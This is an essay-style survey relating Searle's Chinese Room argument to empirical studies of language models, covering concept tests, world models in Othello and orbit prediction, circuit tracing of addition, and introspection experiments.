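Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, the researchers asked it to classify examples, write new ones and edit existing ones. They report failure rates of 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. They doubled the classification figure so that 1 would mean guessing, which means the models misclassified about 28% of the examples.

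In a second test, a model answered a question and then graded its own answer. Claude 3.5 correctly worked out that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but when asked separately, it graded this answer as wrong. When an answer and its grade disagree, one of them must be mistaken, so disagreements give a minimum rate of error. The overall rate was 0.62, which is again doubled, so the models' grades were wrong about 31% of the time.

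These results show that a correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. They give less support to the claim that the models make mistakes people wouldn't, because no group of people did the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. That is plausible for the rhyme, but plenty of people who can define the sunk cost fallacy miss it in a long story about someone's relationship.

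The models in the main test date from 2024 and early 2025. A related test, *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), included two newer ones, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, with their extended reasoning switched off. It compared how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list all the acceptable answers. On one type of problem, both models scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging, while GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower at listing and Opus 0.08 lower. Both showed a large gap on computer code. The gap has therefore narrowed in places but still exists. People show a similar gap, since most can recognise far more capital cities than they can list.

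Such failures do not support Searle's argument, which gives no reason to expect them, since the man in the room makes no mistakes. Anyone who treats a bad rhyme as evidence against understanding should be prepared to treat a good one as evidence for it, which Searle would not do. The failures matter more to functionalists, because a model whose definition of a concept has little influence on how it sorts examples lacks some of the connections that having the concept normally involves.

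### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts well must have learned the law behind what it predicts. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It became very good at predicting where the planets would go next, even in solar systems it had not been trained on.

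Newton explained such orbits by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance r between them:

> F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

The researchers then trained the network further to output the forces. This should have been easy if the network had been using something like Newton's law, but it predicted the forces poorly. The formulas the researchers fitted to its predictions were complicated nonsense and differed from one sample of solar systems to another. Several large language models, including OpenAI's o3, also failed to recover the law when they had to predict forces from a few examples, although such models can easily write it out.

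This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require knowledge of the underlying law. Kepler also described the planets' paths decades before Newton explained them, and he surely understood something about orbits.

The failure also depends on how the network learns. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Ziming Liu and colleagues changed the training so that the network treated positions as continuous quantities and could handle small errors. It then learned to fit ellipses, much as Kepler had. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it developed internal quantities that corresponded to Newton's forces. This is evidence against the idea that networks of this type can only learn shortcuts, though it doesn't show that current language models would pass Vafa's test.

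Neither result would impress Searle, because a man could calculate forces from columns of numbers without knowing that they had anything to do with planets. Searle would be right about the man, and little in the network's numbers connects them with planets in particular.

### A board that nobody described

Othello is a game in which players trap and flip each other's discs on a board of 64 squares. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of legal moves. The model received only a label for each move, with no indication that the labels stood for squares on a board. It learned to continue the lists with legal moves almost without error. Unlike a table of stored games, it could do this even when its training data had left out every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

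The researchers then trained a second network to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity, and it was wrong less than 2% of the time. Since the second network might have been working out the board itself, they also altered the model's activity as if a certain disc had been flipped. The model's next moves changed to fit the altered board, so something inside the model functioned as a record of the board. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found a simpler way to read this record, because the model recorded whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was, not whether it was black or white.

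Later tests suggest that such internal records can be patchy. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues trained a model on taxi routes through New York. Its directions were nearly always legal, but the map they implied contained impossible streets, and the model performed badly with detours. In their 2025 study, models trained on Othello tended to treat different boards alike when both allowed the same next moves. Playing to win requires telling these boards apart, but the models had been trained only to produce legal moves.

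This work bears on Searle's third axiom, that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. The model used only the order of meaningless labels to build a structure that matched the game. But the umbrella argument still applies. If we reflect the whole board in the diagonal through its white starting discs, every legal list of moves is still legal, so nothing in the model determines whether its record is of the actual board or the reflected one. This hardly matters in Othello, where the pattern is all there is to the game, but it would matter for a record that was supposed to be about hamburgers.

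### How a model adds 36 and 59

The best evidence about organisation comes from tracing how a model arrives at a particular answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for parts of the model from "features", which are patterns of activity that each tend to correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. They traced which features influenced which others, then checked some of the results by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

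When the model adds 36 and 59, two processes run side by side.

1. Some features represent the approximate size of each number, and others represent its last digit.
2. One process combines the approximate sizes and arrives at a total of about 92.
3. The other combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9, and arrives at a total ending in 5.
4. Later features put the two results together. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the answer.

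The third step works like a small lookup table. It is not much like Block's machine, though, because the same entry helps with any two numbers that end in a given pair of digits, and the researchers also found the model using it in text that wasn't obviously about arithmetic, such as references to journal volumes.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. They had found a different method inside it. Presumably the model learned to describe addition from people's explanations but developed its own way of adding. The mismatch is good evidence that a model's account of its methods can be wrong, but weak evidence that it doesn't understand addition, because people also misdescribe their own reasoning. The split-brain patient P.S. gave a confident and false explanation of why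 he had chosen a shovel. People who just see that the answer is 95 might also describe the school method if a teacher asked.

Another example resembles the test of changing a mother's home from Harbin to Dalian. When the model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it first activated features for Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it produced "Sacramento". The features therefore affected the answer as a belief about which state was meant would.

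The same study gave the model equivalent sentences in English, French and Chinese that asked for the opposite of "small". Many of the same features, for smallness and for opposites, were active in all three languages, while other features controlled the language of the answer. This makes the model unlike Searle's man, whose Chinese symbols have no connection with what he knows in English. It would be hard to argue that the model understood the English question but not the Chinese one, though Searle would say that it understood neither.

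Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their substitute doesn't reproduce the model perfectly. The examples show that the model sometimes has the sort of organisation functionalists look for, but not how often. Searle would also point out that a man could do every step of the calculation by hand, including suppressing the Texas features, without knowing that they had anything to do with Texas.

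### What models report about their own states

If a model describes its addition wrongly, it might seem pointless to ask a model about itself. In a further study in October 2025, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey looked for cases in which a model's reports depend on what is happening inside it. The main experiment worked like this:

1. Find the pattern of activity that goes with some concept, for example text in capital letters.
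2. Add that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation.
3. Ask whether the model notices an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, and rarely reported one when none had been injected. It sometimes reported an injected concept before writing anything related to it, so in those cases it could not have inferred the injection from its own text.

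In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's response, then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. If he had also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activity, it was more likely to answer that it had meant the word and to make up a reason for it. The answer seems to have depended partly on what the model had been representing beforehand.

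Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, reads these findings sceptically. He mentions other studies in which models trained to behave in a certain way could describe this tendency when asked. He accepts that internal states can cause accurate reports, but denies that this amounts to self-awareness in the sense that matters to him. He also cites Lindsey's own warning that models have learned how an introspective person talks, and would talk that way whether or not they could introspect.

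The injection experiment partly answers the worry that models' reports about themselves only imitate how people talk, because a model couldn't learn from human text which concept a researcher had just injected. But the model succeeded only about one time in five, which is a poor basis for trusting its reports about itself in general. The finding also doesn't bear directly on whether models have experiences, since a car's warning light can indicate an engine fault without the car feeling anything.

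Searle could add that the man in the room might follow rules for checking a set of numbers and writing a report about it in Chinese without knowing that he had reported anything. That is true, but an injected concept would change the Chinese answers about the system's state but not the man's own report in English.

### Grades of understanding

Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz think such findings call for something more precise than asking whether models understand. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), they propose three grades of understanding.

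- *Conceptual understanding* requires a model to connect the different ways in which one thing can appear. The features for smallness that respond to several languages are an example.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* requires it to connect concepts through facts and to keep track of changes, as the Othello model does when a disc flips.
- *Principled understanding* requires it to grasp what connects many facts, so that it no longer has to store them one by one.

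Nanda and colleagues found a good example of the third grade in a small network that learned to add numbers on a cycle of 113, the way hours go round on a clock. At first it memorised the sums it had seen and got the others wrong. After much more training, it began to get the unseen sums right too. Nanda's group found that it had learned to represent the numbers as angles around a circle and add the angles. Kaernbach's volunteers learned similar arithmetic with letters, but a network that starts with arbitrary symbols can apparently learn the cycle on its own.

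Beckmann and Queloz don't conclude that models think as we do. A model may use a principle, a stored fact and several rough shortcuts at once, and one of the shortcuts may determine its output. This would help explain why a model can define a rhyme scheme and then fail to rhyme. The grades of understanding are useful because a model can have one of them in arithmetic but not in physics. But they describe understanding in terms of internal connections, and Searle would object that this assumes functionalism and that even the third grade is only a very good program.

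Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, rejects both the claim that models think like people and the claim that they have no understanding. He points out that training does not produce a table of ready-made replies, although models sometimes reproduce passages word for word. He recommends asking which tasks a system can do reliably, separately from whether it is an agent with beliefs and desires. This is sensible advice for anyone deciding whether to use a model, but it doesn't settle the dispute with Searle, who would ask whether being able to do the tasks is the same as understanding them.

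Fenoglio goes much further than Lin and holds that no experiment on a model could show that it takes part in language as people do. On his view, to assert something is to make a commitment that others can challenge and that the speaker may have to justify or withdraw. When a chatbot gives a false answer, only people can judge it false or be held responsible for acting on it. More capable models would not change this, because having standing among other speakers is not an ability that a test could detect. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines that standing.

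This objection differs from Searle's because it doesn't rely on biology or on what the man in the room experiences. It explains well why we shouldn't let a company blame its chatbot for bad advice, but it is less convincing as an account of understanding. The people outside Searle's room think a Chinese speaker wrote the man's notes, so they challenge them, ask for reasons and expect the writer to stand by them. If they traced the notes to the man, they could hold him responsible. He would then have much of the standing that Fenoglio describes without understanding any Chinese.
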